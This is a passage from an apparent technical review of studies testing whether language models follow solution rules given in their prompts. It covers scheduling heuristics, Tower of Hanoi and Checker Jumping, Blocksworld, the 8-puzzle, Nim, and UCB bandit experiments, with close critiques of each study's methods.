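A follow-up with Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, also points to rare failures. Cao and colleagues added irrelevant text, design targets and bottleneck scores to the prompt one at a time, and separately changed the format of the fullest prompt. None of these changed the average makespan by more than 0.2%, although the largest single increase was 4.6%. They concluded that richer prompts make occasional bad schedules more likely rather than making every decision worse. The result with irrelevant text suggests that a longer prompt does little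 harm by itself, which is reassuring for studies that put a rule in the prompt.

#### Why parity is compatible with a strategy-use gap

Ten models scheduled the 70 instances with the basic prompt. Their schedules averaged between 1.01% (Qwen3-8B) and 1.93% (GPT-5 Mini) above the best ones found. The 24 fixed rules averaged between 1.11% and 51.52%, with a median of 1.94%, so all ten models did at least as well as the median rule. Qwen3-8B's small lead over the best rule was not statistically significant.

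The worst rule always takes the quickest operation and the machine that can do it fastest. If models simply chose whatever was quickest, they should have done about as badly. They did better, so their usual strategy must be more sensible, at least on these problems.

This near-parity can be consistent with the PDR-Bench result, in which a model did worse than the rule in its prompt, because the two benchmarks use different baselines. PDR-Bench compares the model with the winning rule on each instance, while DynaSchedBench compares it with one fixed rule across all instances. Suppose rule A takes 100 hours on one instance and 104 on another, and rule B takes 104 and 100. A model that takes 101 hours on both beats either rule's average of 102, but is 1% slower than the winning rule on each instance. If its prompt named the winning rule each time and the model did not follow that rule, it would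 have a strategy-use gap on both instances despite having a better average than either rule.

If Qwen3-8B ignored an instruction to use the best fixed rule and carried on as before, it would still perform slightly better than that rule.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar words

Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller (2025), in *A Knapsack by Any Other Name*, asked whether models solve optimisation problems by reasoning or by recalling textbook methods. They used three classic problems:

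- **Graph colouring:** colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that no two connected points match.
- **Knapsack:** choose the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.
- **Travelling salesman:** find the shortest round trip through a set of cities.

Their dataset, EHOP, presents each instance in textbook wording and as three everyday stories. Graph colouring, for example, becomes a teacher's problem of putting friends in separate groups. Each version also has an inverted form. In inverted colouring, no two *unconnected* points may share a colour, but they also swapped the connected and unconnected pairs, so the same colouring remains correct and the difficulty doesn't change.

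One study compared the models with three greedy rules. One colours the points with the most connections first, another packs the items with the highest value per kilogram first, and the third always goes to the nearest unvisited city. One type of prompt included a worked example that applies a greedy method to another instance. This is close to giving the model a strategy, though the prompt contains no instruction to use it.

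The table shows the percentage of textbook problems solved optimally. GPT-4o had the worked example, while DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, did not. The "greedy fails" columns use a separate set of instances that the greedy rules do not solve optimally.

| Problem | Greedy rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, greedy fails | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, greedy fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 98.0 | 60.0 | 25.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
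| Knapsack | 75.3 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 62.7 | 48.7 |
| Travelling salesman | 30.7 | 37.3 | 20.7 | 34.7 | 32.0 |

GPT-4o did much worse than the greedy rule on graph colouring, even though it had seen a greedy solution. In 37.3% of cases it gave an invalid answer, such as the same colour for two connected points. The greedy rule can't make this mistake, because it checks a point's neighbours before colouring it. Most of GPT-4o's failures therefore came from errors in keeping track of the network rather than from a poor but valid strategy.

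Duchnowski and colleagues take the drop in performance on instances where greedy fails as evidence that models mostly follow greedy strategies. They may be right, but these instances could also be harder for other reasons. A model that applied exactly these greedy rules would score zero on them, and GPT-4o did not. Comparing its individual answers with the greedy ones would be a better test. A different simple rule, packing the most valuable items first regardless of weight, solved 61.3% of the knapsack instances in this set, far more than GPT-4o.

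DeepSeek-R1 clearly had a better method for graph colouring. Its weak travelling salesman score came from unusable answers, since every valid route it gave was the shortest. Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 of its failed attempts across the three problems and found that in 93 it had run out of tokens before settling on a solution.

Putting the colouring problems in everyday wording lowered GPT-4o's score by only 4.7 points on average, but inverting them lowered it from 60.0% to 0.7%. Some of these failures may occur because GPT-4o solves the familiar textbook problem instead, since about 29% of its wrong answers would have been optimal under the textbook rules. GPT-4o finds the optimum on only 60% of textbook problems, so if it is equally accurate when it solves the textbook problem by mistake, such mistakes could account for up to about half of the failures. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained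 to reason, also fell from 100% to 38% on the inverted version, so this training did not eliminate the drop.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of EHOP with models from late 2026. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, using 12 pairs of similar problems. One problem in each pair has a known fast algorithm and the other is NP-complete, meaning that no fast algorithm is known. They had a language model rewrite the problems to hide their textbook origins, and asked 12 models to write programs that solve them.

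The rewriting reduced average accuracy by 29.6 percentage points on the easier problems and 19.5 on the harder ones. Wording therefore still matters, but these figures probably exaggerate its effect on ordinary prompts, because the rewriting model kept changing each problem until a panel of other models failed, and the 12 models in the average include small, older ones.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94.4% of the rewritten easier problems and 68.4% of the harder ones. One of the easier problems is scheduling jobs that must all pass through the same two machines in the same order. A simple sorting method called Johnson's rule gives the schedule that finishes all the jobs soonest. GPT-5.6 Sol and two of Google's Gemini Flash models solved every version of this problem. They could recognise it when it was rewritten and write a correct program for it, but the program then did the scheduling. Similarly,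 in *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), models write stock-ordering policies as code, and the code then computes the orders. Neither study tested whether the models could apply such a rule themselves, one decision at a time.

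## Puzzles with the solution algorithm written in the prompt

The best of 24 scheduling rules may not be optimal, so a model that departs from it sometimes does better. Some puzzles, however, have a complete solution that provably works at every size. An experimenter can write that solution into the prompt, ask a model for the moves and have a program check each one.

In June 2025, Apple researchers gave models the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and reported that the models failed at about the same puzzle size with it as without it. The failures were real, but they are weaker evidence about how well models use a supplied strategy than they seem, mainly because the models almost certainly knew the algorithm already.

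### The Tower of Hanoi

The puzzle has three pegs and N disks of different sizes. All the disks start on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to rebuild the stack on the third peg. Each move transfers the top disk from one peg to another, and no disk may rest on a smaller one.

The standard solution is recursive, which means that it solves the puzzle by solving smaller versions of the same puzzle:

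1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the middle peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the third peg.
3. Move the N − 1 disks from the middle peg onto the largest disk.

Steps 1 and 3 are Hanoi puzzles with one disk fewer, so the same three steps solve them, and so on down to a single disk. If M(N) is the number of moves for N disks, then

M(N) = 2 × M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2^N − 1 moves. No shorter solution exists. The largest disk has to move at least once, and before it can, all the others must be on the peg it is neither leaving nor going to. Getting them there takes at least M(N − 1) moves, and so does putting them back on top of the largest disk.

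With three disks, numbered from 1 (smallest) to 3, and pegs numbered from 0 to 2, the seven moves are:

| Move | Disk | From, to | Peg 0 | Peg 1 | Peg 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 3, 2, 1 | | |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 3, 2 | | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 | 2, 1 | |
| 4 | 3 | 0 to 2 | | 2, 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 to 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 to 2 | 1 | | 3, 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 to 2 | | | 3, 2, 1 |

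Eight disks need 255 moves and ten need 1,023.

### The same collapse with the algorithm

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared some of them with versions that don't reason at length. The puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, jumping checkers, crossing a river and restacking blocks. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and a simulator accepted any legal sequence of moves that reached the goal, even if it was longer than necessary.

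On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their success rates then fell to nearly zero. When the researchers added pseudocode for the recursive algorithm to the prompt, accuracy didn't improve and still collapsed at about the same number of disks. This surprised them, because carrying out an algorithm should take much less computation than inventing one. They concluded that the models have limited ability to follow logical steps.

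The models probably didn't need the pseudocode, though. The Hanoi algorithm is a standard textbook example of recursion, so they likely knew it already, and the ordinary prompt contained the three-disk solution. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that the models had trouble executing the algorithm rather than finding it. It is little evidence about whether a model can use a strategy that it doesn't already know. Using the pseudocode was also optional, since the prompt told the model that it "can use" the algorithm as a scratchpad.

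The point of collapse is also a coarse measure, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model makes independent errors at a constant rate and solves seven-disk puzzles half the time, it will solve eight-disk puzzles a quarter of the time and ten-disk puzzles less than 1% of the time. A prompt that halved its error rate would let it handle only one more disk at the same success rate. Twenty-five attempts might not reveal this improvement, since even a model with a true success rate of 10% has a 7% chance of failing all 25. So the result rules out a large benefit from the pseudocode, but not a moderate one.

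A constant error rate doesn't explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. The models also reasoned less as puzzles became too hard for them to solve, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

### A search is not a rule

Shojaee and colleagues ran the same test on Checker Jumping, which models are less likely to know, to answer the objection that Hanoi is too familiar. N red checkers and N blue ones face each other in a line with one empty space between them, and the two colours must swap places. A checker can move forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour, but can't go back. The shortest solution takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves. Performance again collapsed at about the same puzzle size with the algorithm in the prompt as without it.

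The pseudocode for this puzzle has the model search for a solution by trying every legal move and backing up when it gets stuck. It doesn't indicate which move is right. With two checkers on each side, for example, moving red twice at the start leaves no legal moves, and a solver following the pseudocode discovers this only by trying it. The model therefore still has to do most of the work that a known rule is supposed to remove.

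The checker puzzle does have a short solution rule. With N checkers on each side, the colours take turns moving in runs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to N, then N twice more, then back down to 1. For two checkers on each side, red moves once, blue twice, red twice, blue twice and red once, which makes eight moves. The rule doesn't need to specify which checker moves because each colour never has more than one legal move. Supplying this rule would have tested whether a model benefits from a solution it may not have known, which the Hanoi experiment could not test.

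### Long answers and lost positions

The first published objections concerned the length of the answers. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that models either run out of tokens or stop early to avoid writing a very long list of moves. At about 10 tokens per move, though, the eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens available. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests that the models shortened their answers anyway.

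If a model had only cut its list of moves short, the moves it did give should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. Most failures therefore look like mistakes rather than omissions, although models may still have reasoned less carefully about puzzles with long answers.

They also tested whether random sampling was to blame, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, so that it always chose the most likely token. It then failed at eight disks, while the usual setting gave an 18.2% success rate at that size. Sampling was helping slightly, if anything. (A rate of 18.2% is impossible with 25 attempts, but 4 out of 22 would produce it, so the researchers probably discarded a few badly formatted answers.)

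Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy", in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact figures and says there were too few trials for good statistics, but the result is plausible. It is good evidence that these models knew the algorithm, but no evidence that they can carry it out, because the computer that runs the program makes all 32,767 moves.

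Lawsen's other main criticism, that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those puzzles. The error matters less here because nobody supplied an algorithm for river crossing.

#### A few moves at a time

If long answers cause the failures, asking for a few moves at a time should prevent them. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a fixed number of moves, then prompted it again from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more.

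So the failures don't depend on the model writing one long answer. Small errors can still explain them, because the model has to make just as many correct moves in total. Two copies of the model taking turns performed even worse. They had trouble with as few as four disks, and usually went back and forth between legal positions without reaching the goal.

The same study tested river crossings that do have solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs of people when the boat held four, but had great difficulty with five pairs when the boat held three. The larger puzzle takes more moves but can be solved in many more ways, so the number of moves alone is a poor measure of difficulty.

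#### A program that keeps track of the disks

A model that writes out a list of moves also has to track where every disk is. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) removed this need in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time through a program that blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. Both models failed on smaller puzzles this way than when they wrote out the whole solution at once.

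So losing track of the disks can't be the only cause of the failures. A single mistake can't be fatal either, because every Hanoi move is reversible. The models instead went round in loops. With eight disks, about 40% of returns to an earlier position were followed by a continuation the model had already tried. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so the exact sizes at which the models failed are unreliable. They also used the ordinary versions of the models rather than the reasoning ones.

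Neither this test nor the one with Gemini 2.5 Pro reports giving the model an algorithm. Even the recursive pseudocode would have been awkward to use, because it generates the whole list from the start. A model that sees only a position halfway through has to work out which step of which smaller puzzle it has reached. A more suitable rule would work from any position:

1. Start with the largest disk, and make the third peg its target.
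2. If the disk is on its target, give the next smaller disk the same target. If not, note the disk and its target, and give the next smaller disk the remaining peg as its target.
3. After checking every disk, move the last one noted to its target.

After the first move in the table above, disk 3 belongs on peg 2 but is on peg 0, so disk 2 should go to peg 1. Disk 2 isn't there, so disk 1 should be on peg 2, where it already is. Disk 2 is therefore the last misplaced disk found, and the rule moves it to peg 1, as in the table. The rule takes one short pass through the disks, and a model could still use it after making a mistake. Adding the rule to the environment of Su and colleagues would show whether the looping models lacked a usable strategy or failed to apply one.

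### Small errors and hard steps

In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) offer an explanation for why the models failed even though they knew the algorithm and had room for the answer. They suggest that each step introduces small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a network picks out the relevant parts of earlier text, and that these errors build up until they are large enough to produce a wrong token. This explanation doesn't involve a sudden loss of reasoning.

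They derive a formula from this idea, with two adjustable numbers, in which accuracy stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls. They tested it on eight kinds of repetitive task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. The formula matched the measured accuracy well in most cases, including some in which the prompt spelled out the algorithm, but failed completely in one. A good fit only modestly supports the proposed mechanism, because other causes could produce similar curves. The fit does show that an apparent collapse may be a gradual decline, which looks especially steep for the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the work.

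Accumulated error explains only part of these failures. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) put the optimal strategy in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, and tested newer models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort. In one condition, each move had its own prompt, with the rules, the strategy and the current position but nothing about earlier moves.

On the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across steps, and its error rate was at most 8% on any step in puzzles with up to 12 disks. Majority voting can remove most errors of this kind. Cao and Yuan used it on PDR-Bench, and another research group used it to complete a Hanoi solution of more than a million moves.

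In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most steps had almost no errors, but on a few "hard steps" the models were wrong more than half the time, so voting can't fix them. These hard steps appeared for o4-mini with 12 or more checkers on each side and for GPT-5.2 with 15.

To make these errors, the model must have misread the board, misapplied the strategy, written the next position incorrectly or preferred another move. It was given the strategy and saw only the current board, so the errors can't come from a missing strategy, a long answer, a forgotten position or an earlier mistake. Different models had trouble with largely different steps, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. It would be hard to tell reversion from other mistakes here, because a position has at most two legal moves.

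GPT-5.2 sometimes got past a hard step if it started a few moves earlier and wrote several moves in a row. Pushkin and Abbé used this in a method where the model looks ahead when its answers disagree. With it, o4-mini could solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, compared with 11 when it made each move separately.

Even 11 on each side requires 143 moves, whereas the models that had only the search pseudocode collapsed at around four on each side, or 24 moves. The models and the prompting also differed between the two studies, so the better algorithm may explain only part of the improvement. o4-mini and GPT-5.2 are well behind the leading models of late 2026, so the sizes at which they failed probably understate what current models can do.

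### Teaching an algorithm by example in Blocksworld

Before the Hanoi experiment, researchers had already argued about algorithms supplied in the prompt for Blocksworld, a puzzle in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. One simple method always works, though it may use more moves than necessary. The solver puts every block on the table, then builds the required stacks from the bottom up.

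*Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether worked examples could teach procedures like this to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The prompts showed either a general method or one that suited only a narrow type of problem. The examples helped substantially only when they closely matched the problem, and the benefit soon faded when the required stack was taller than those in the examples. A model that had learned the procedure should have been able to continue it for a few more blocks, so the researchers concluded that the models were copying a pattern.

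Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*. The examples in their prompts show a search, including wrong turns, and have the model restate the position of the blocks at intervals. With these prompts, models beat the human baseline on a standard set of Blocksworld problems without outside help.

The two results are compatible. A standard test with small problems measures whether the prompt helps at sizes like those in the examples, while the earlier study tested larger ones. Restating the position may also have fixed a memory problem rather than taught the models to plan. These models are all old now, but the test with taller stacks is still a good design because it distinguishes models that use a general rule from models that imitate the examples.

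### The 8-puzzle: legal moves without a rule

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) uses a similar search prompt for the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three grid with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The solver slides tiles into the space until the numbers are in order. Schepanowski and Ling gave the same 50 puzzles to GPT-5-Thinking, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a small Llama model.

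One prompt told the models to prefer positions with a low value of

f = g + h

where g is the number of moves made so far and h is the total distance of the tiles from their correct places. A program that searches in this way and keeps track of the alternatives solves every solvable board. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% with this prompt on its first attempt, compared with 22% after ordinary worked examples and 8% with only the rules of the puzzle. The step from 22% to 30% is only four puzzles, so it may be chance. The search instructions didn't improve the results of the other models, and GPT-5-mini solved fewer puzzles with them.

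A 70-point shortfall may overstate the strategy-use gap, because the formula only ranks positions. To use it properly, a solver also has to store many boards and return to an earlier one when a promising line fails. The three worked examples in the prompt need at most six moves and hardly any backtracking, while many of the test puzzles need more than 20 moves.

In another test, a program listed the legal moves at each turn, and the model had to pick one. No model solved any of the 50 puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board every time, which ended the run, while GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

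This result counts against the models less than it seems to. The prompt told the models to use any heuristic they liked and answer with a single number. It showed them the previous move but not the boards they had already visited, so they could not recognise a longer loop. A program with no memory of earlier boards that always made the move with the lowest h would also get stuck on many puzzles, and would have been a useful baseline. Schepanowski and Ling removed the work of finding legal moves but left nearly all the planning, so the test is not evidence about models that have a known best rule.

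### Nim: a rule that fits in a few lines

Nim has the kind of rule that the 8-puzzle lacks. Two players take turns to remove any number of stones from one pile. In the version considered here, whoever takes the last stone loses. The best move follows from writing the pile sizes in binary and counting the 1s in each column. For piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
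| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Every count is even, so the "Nim-sum" is zero, and the player who has to move loses against perfect play. Any move changes a single pile and makes at least one count odd, and the opponent can then make them all even again. For example, if the first player takes four stones from the pile of 7, the piles are 1, 3, 5 and 3, and only the fours column is odd. Taking four stones from the pile of 5 leaves 1, 3, 1 and 3, which makes every count even.

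The rule changes near the end because the player who takes the last stone loses. When a move would leave only piles of one stone, the player should leave an odd number of them. With piles of 1, 1 and 3, a player following the usual rule would remove the whole pile of 3, but the winning move is to take two stones from it, leaving three piles of 1.

In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026), models played 100 games from 1, 3, 5, 7 against each of several opponents, moving first in half of them. One opponent was a search program that evaluated each move by simulating random continuations. Another played perfectly, so a model could win only the 50 games in which it moved second.

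| Model | Wins against the search program (of 100) | Wins against the perfect player (at most 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 50 |
| GLM-5.2 | 94 | 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86 | 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 72 | 44 |
| GPT-5 mini | 68 | 49 |

The three strongest models won every winnable game against the perfect player. Their records against the search program are harder to interpret, because a model that moves first can win only if the program makes a mistake. GPT-5.4 may have made no bad moves in its 14 losses.

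Changing the wording made little difference to these three models. In one version, players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes, which is the same game with the action reversed. The models still played almost perfectly, whereas GPT-4o had failed almost completely on the inverted colouring problems described earlier. In most cases the models identified the game as Nim in their reasoning, so they may have recalled the rule and applied it.

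The prompts appear to have contained only the rules of the game, so this experiment doesn't measure the strategy-use gap directly. It does suggest that strong 2026 models can apply a compact rule without a program, even if they have to supply the rule themselves. The same three models each lost all ten of their Connect Four games against a search program. That game has no comparably short rule, and a player has to work through many possible continuations. Rada and Lisý suggest that applying a known formula may be easier for models than reasoning about positions in this way. But a game of Nim from 1, 3, 5, 7 lasts at most 16 moves, so these results don't show how reliably the same models would apply a rule 255 times in a row.

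## Bandit problems: working out the right choice and not making it

In Nim, the position determines the winning move, but in a bandit problem the player doesn't know how good each option is and can only find out by trying it. Some good rules for bandits are short formulas, so a model can write out the calculation before it chooses, and an experimenter can check the calculation and the choice separately. Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B this way and found that, by their scoring, it usually calculated correctly but then usually chose the wrong option.

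### Bandits, regret and the UCB rule

Bandit problems are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A player faces several machines, called *arms*. Each pays out at random around a fixed average that the player doesn't know, and a pull gives information only about the arm pulled. The player has to balance *exploiting* the arm that looks best against *exploring* others that may be better.

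*Regret* is what the player loses by not knowing the best arm from the start. If μ\* is the average payout of the best arm and μ(t) is the average payout of the arm pulled at step t, then

regret = sum of (μ\* − μ(t)) over all pulls

With two arms that pay 0.6 and 0.7 on average, every pull of the worse one adds 0.1 to the regret.

The *upper confidence bound* rule, or UCB, gives each arm a score and pulls the arm with the highest:

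score = average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms the player knows little about. An untried arm has an infinite score, so UCB begins by trying every arm once. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty, because the score is a deliberately high estimate of the reward the arm might give.

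Suppose a player has made 55 pulls:

| Arm | Pulls | Average reward | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.77 |

UCB picks B, while a *greedy* player, who always takes the arm with the highest average, picks A. If B's average stayed at 0.5, UCB would pull it 28 times in a row before returning to A.

### In what sense UCB is near-optimal

If the arms' averages never change and rewards lie between 0 and 1, UCB's regret grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pulls, so regret per pull shrinks towards zero. No rule that works well on every bandit of this kind can make regret grow more slowly.

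This guarantee concerns how regret grows in long games, so it tells us little about a game of 50 pulls. Another rule may still have a fraction of UCB's regret. UCB also does not account for when the game ends. If the example above had only one pull left, UCB would still choose B, even though the player could never use the information. If the number of pulls and the odds of each possible average are known, a computer can in principle work out the best strategy exactly, and that strategy is generally not UCB.

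With 20 buttons and 50 presses, Gemma 2 9B and 27B had lower regret than UCB, which has to spend 20 presses trying each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short game, which is fair, but it also means UCB was not the best strategy for that game. In *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested four arms whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds, and people had lower regret than UCB and the other standard algorithms.

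### Checking the calculation and the choice

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B on 64 games of 50 steps each. They instructed the model to act according to UCB. It had to write down the algorithm, compute the value of every button and then choose one based on those values. It could write up to 2,048 tokens per step, eight times the study's usual limit.

A program then calculated the true UCB values from the same history of presses and rewards. To score "knowing", the researchers checked whether the button with the highest value in the model's working also had the highest true value. The values didn't have to match, because the model was poor at logarithms and square roots but usually came close enough.

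To score "doing", they sorted the model's actions into three groups:

- **Optimal:** the button with the highest UCB value.
- **Greedy:** the button with the highest UCB value among those already tried, if this was not the optimal button.
- **Other:** any other button.

The model calculated correctly in 87% of steps (89% in the appendix). But even when its calculations were correct, it took the greedy action 58% of the time and the optimal action only 21%.

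The paper is unclear about whether these two figures are shares of all steps or only of the steps with correct calculations. They are probably shares of all steps, because the caption of the results table gives the top row's total as 87%, which leaves 8% for other actions. In that case, about 67% of correct calculations were followed by the greedy choice, 24% by the optimal choice and 9% by another action. The introduction gives a different figure for greedy choices, 64%. On any of these readings, a correct calculation led to the right choice at most about a quarter of the time.

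The program checks the model's calculation in the same step as its action. If the calculation is correct and the choice is wrong, the model is unlikely to have misunderstood the formula or miscounted the presses. Regret alone could not have shown where the failure occurred, and neither can makespan alone in scheduling. Cao and Yuan suspected a similar greedy habit there but had no such check.

### A reluctance to try new buttons

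Under this definition, a choice can count as "greedy" only while at least one button remains untried. An untried button has an infinite UCB value, so it ranks above every tried one. Once the model has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is also the best overall, so pressing it counts as optimal.

So in every step counted in the 58%, the model pressed a button it had already tried when UCB required a new one. The figure is not evidence about choices like the one between A and B above, where the player has tried both. The calculation was also easy in these steps, because the model only had to recognise that an untried button has an infinite value. One omission can also be counted many times, since a model that never tries the last button could be labelled greedy at every step until the game ends.

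The paper's printed example fits this pattern. The model had pressed blue four times, green seven times and none of the other buttons. It calculated values of 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, which should have been about 1.58 and 1.6. It correctly gave the other buttons infinite values and said it would explore them later, but then it wrote that green had the highest value and pressed green.

In this case, the model acted on its written conclusion, but that conclusion contradicted its own numbers, so the error was in comparing the values rather than in carrying out the decision. To find out how common this is, one could also record which button the model names as best before it answers. Grid-world experiments by Okcu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning affects the action. When they transplanted the beginning of a model's reasoning from one decision into another, the action followed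 the transplanted text.

Gemma behaved similarly without the UCB instruction. In 50 presses, the 27B model tried about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty, and it mostly stopped trying new ones after the first ten presses. This makes reversion more plausible here than on PDR-Bench, because Gemma's errors when given the rule resemble a habit the researchers measured separately. But they didn't compare the same situations with and without the instruction, so they can't say how many of the greedy choices were reversions.

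The tendency to copy earlier choices also depends on the model. When one button was repeated many times in the history, the 2B version of Gemma chose it again in up to 96% of cases, even if another button had given a higher reward. The 27B version did so in only 14%.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, ran a small replication with Qwen2.5-7B, using 64 three-armed games of 50 steps each. The prompt supplied the UCB formula. The model's reasoning was correct in only 13.7% of steps, and the model acted on it in 41.6% of those steps. Reasoning that named an arm at random would be right about a third of the time, so the scoring probably counted missing or unreadable calculations as errors. A model that ignored its reasoning and chose at random would also pick the arm it had named about a third of the time, not much less than 41.6%.

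The replication found the same kind of gap, but this model's bigger problem was calculating the right choice. Wang and colleagues also tested a version they had trained to draft a plan before searching scientific papers. It reasoned correctly in 16.5% of steps and acted on the result in 50.3% of those steps. This is a modest improvement, but the training had nothing to do with bandits.

### Rewarding the model's own reasoning

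Schmied and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning, mainly on the 2B and 9B models. Each model wrote out its reasoning and pressed a button, and training made the text that led to higher rewards more likely. An answer without a valid button received a 5-point penalty.

After 30,000 updates, both models had lower regret. When there were ten buttons, the share that the 2B model tried fell early in training but ended 12 percentage points higher than it started. Schmied and colleagues describe the result as a narrower knowing-doing gap, but the evidence for this is indirect because they ran the UCB test on the 27B model, which had not had this training.

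They also tried seven ways to make the models explore more. The most effective, and one of the simplest, was to make the model press every button once at the start. With this change and no training, the 27B model's regret came close to UCB's. The model seems to have chosen sensibly once it had a reward for each button, which again suggests that the main problem was failing to try new ones.

Awarding an extra point during training for each new button pressed also worked well, raising the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70% and bringing regret closer to UCB's. The effects varied for the other aids, which were random presses 10% of the time, shuffled button names, a summary of past rewards, a request to correct the first answer, and a vote among 16 answers.

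Written reasoning was essential. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model that used it. Raising the limit on written reasoning from 256 to 512 tokens during training brought the 2B model to about the level of the trained 9B model.

Copying UCB worked better than learning from rewards. A model trained on 32,000 games played by UCB had about the same regret as UCB itself, whether or not the training examples included the calculations.

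### Students greedier than their teacher

A model can match UCB's regret without having learned UCB. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and examined how they played. They trained some models on worked UCB calculations. They trained others by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB and 0 otherwise, and let these models reason in any way.

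The table shows results for the 7B model in 64 games, each with five arms and 300 pulls, six times as many as in training. The last column gives the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm again after pull 50.

| Player | Best arm chosen (%) | Arm with highest average so far chosen (%) | Best arm abandoned (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 80.6 | 95.4 | 3.1 |
| Model trained on UCB calculations | 81.3 | 95.5 | 6.2 |
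| Model rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7 | 97.0 | 7.8 |
| Greedy rule | 71.7 | 98.3 | 25.0 |
| Untrained model | 63.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 |

The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best arm more often than its teacher did. It was also slightly greedier and abandoned the best arm in more games. That last difference is only five games against two, so it is weak evidence by itself, but the written reasoning shows how it could happen. In 98% of its answers, the model mentioned a formula that looks like UCB but isn't:

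- **Teacher:** average + C × √(ln t / n)
- **Student:** average + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

The constant C was 0.5. In the teacher's formula, t keeps rising, so a neglected arm's bonus grows until UCB tries it again. The student's bonus depends only on how many times the player has pulled that arm, so it stays the same until the player pulls it again.

For example, suppose A has averaged 0.6 over 50 pulls and B has averaged 0.2 over 5. Both formulas choose A. If A's average stays the same, the teacher returns to B after 138 pulls in total. Under the student's formula, B's score stays at about 0.50 and A's never falls below 0.6, so the student never pulls B again, even if B is the better arm and just had a bad start.

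The model didn't follow its formula exactly either. It often made arithmetic errors, and when it departed from the formula, it chose the greedy arm more than 86% of the time.

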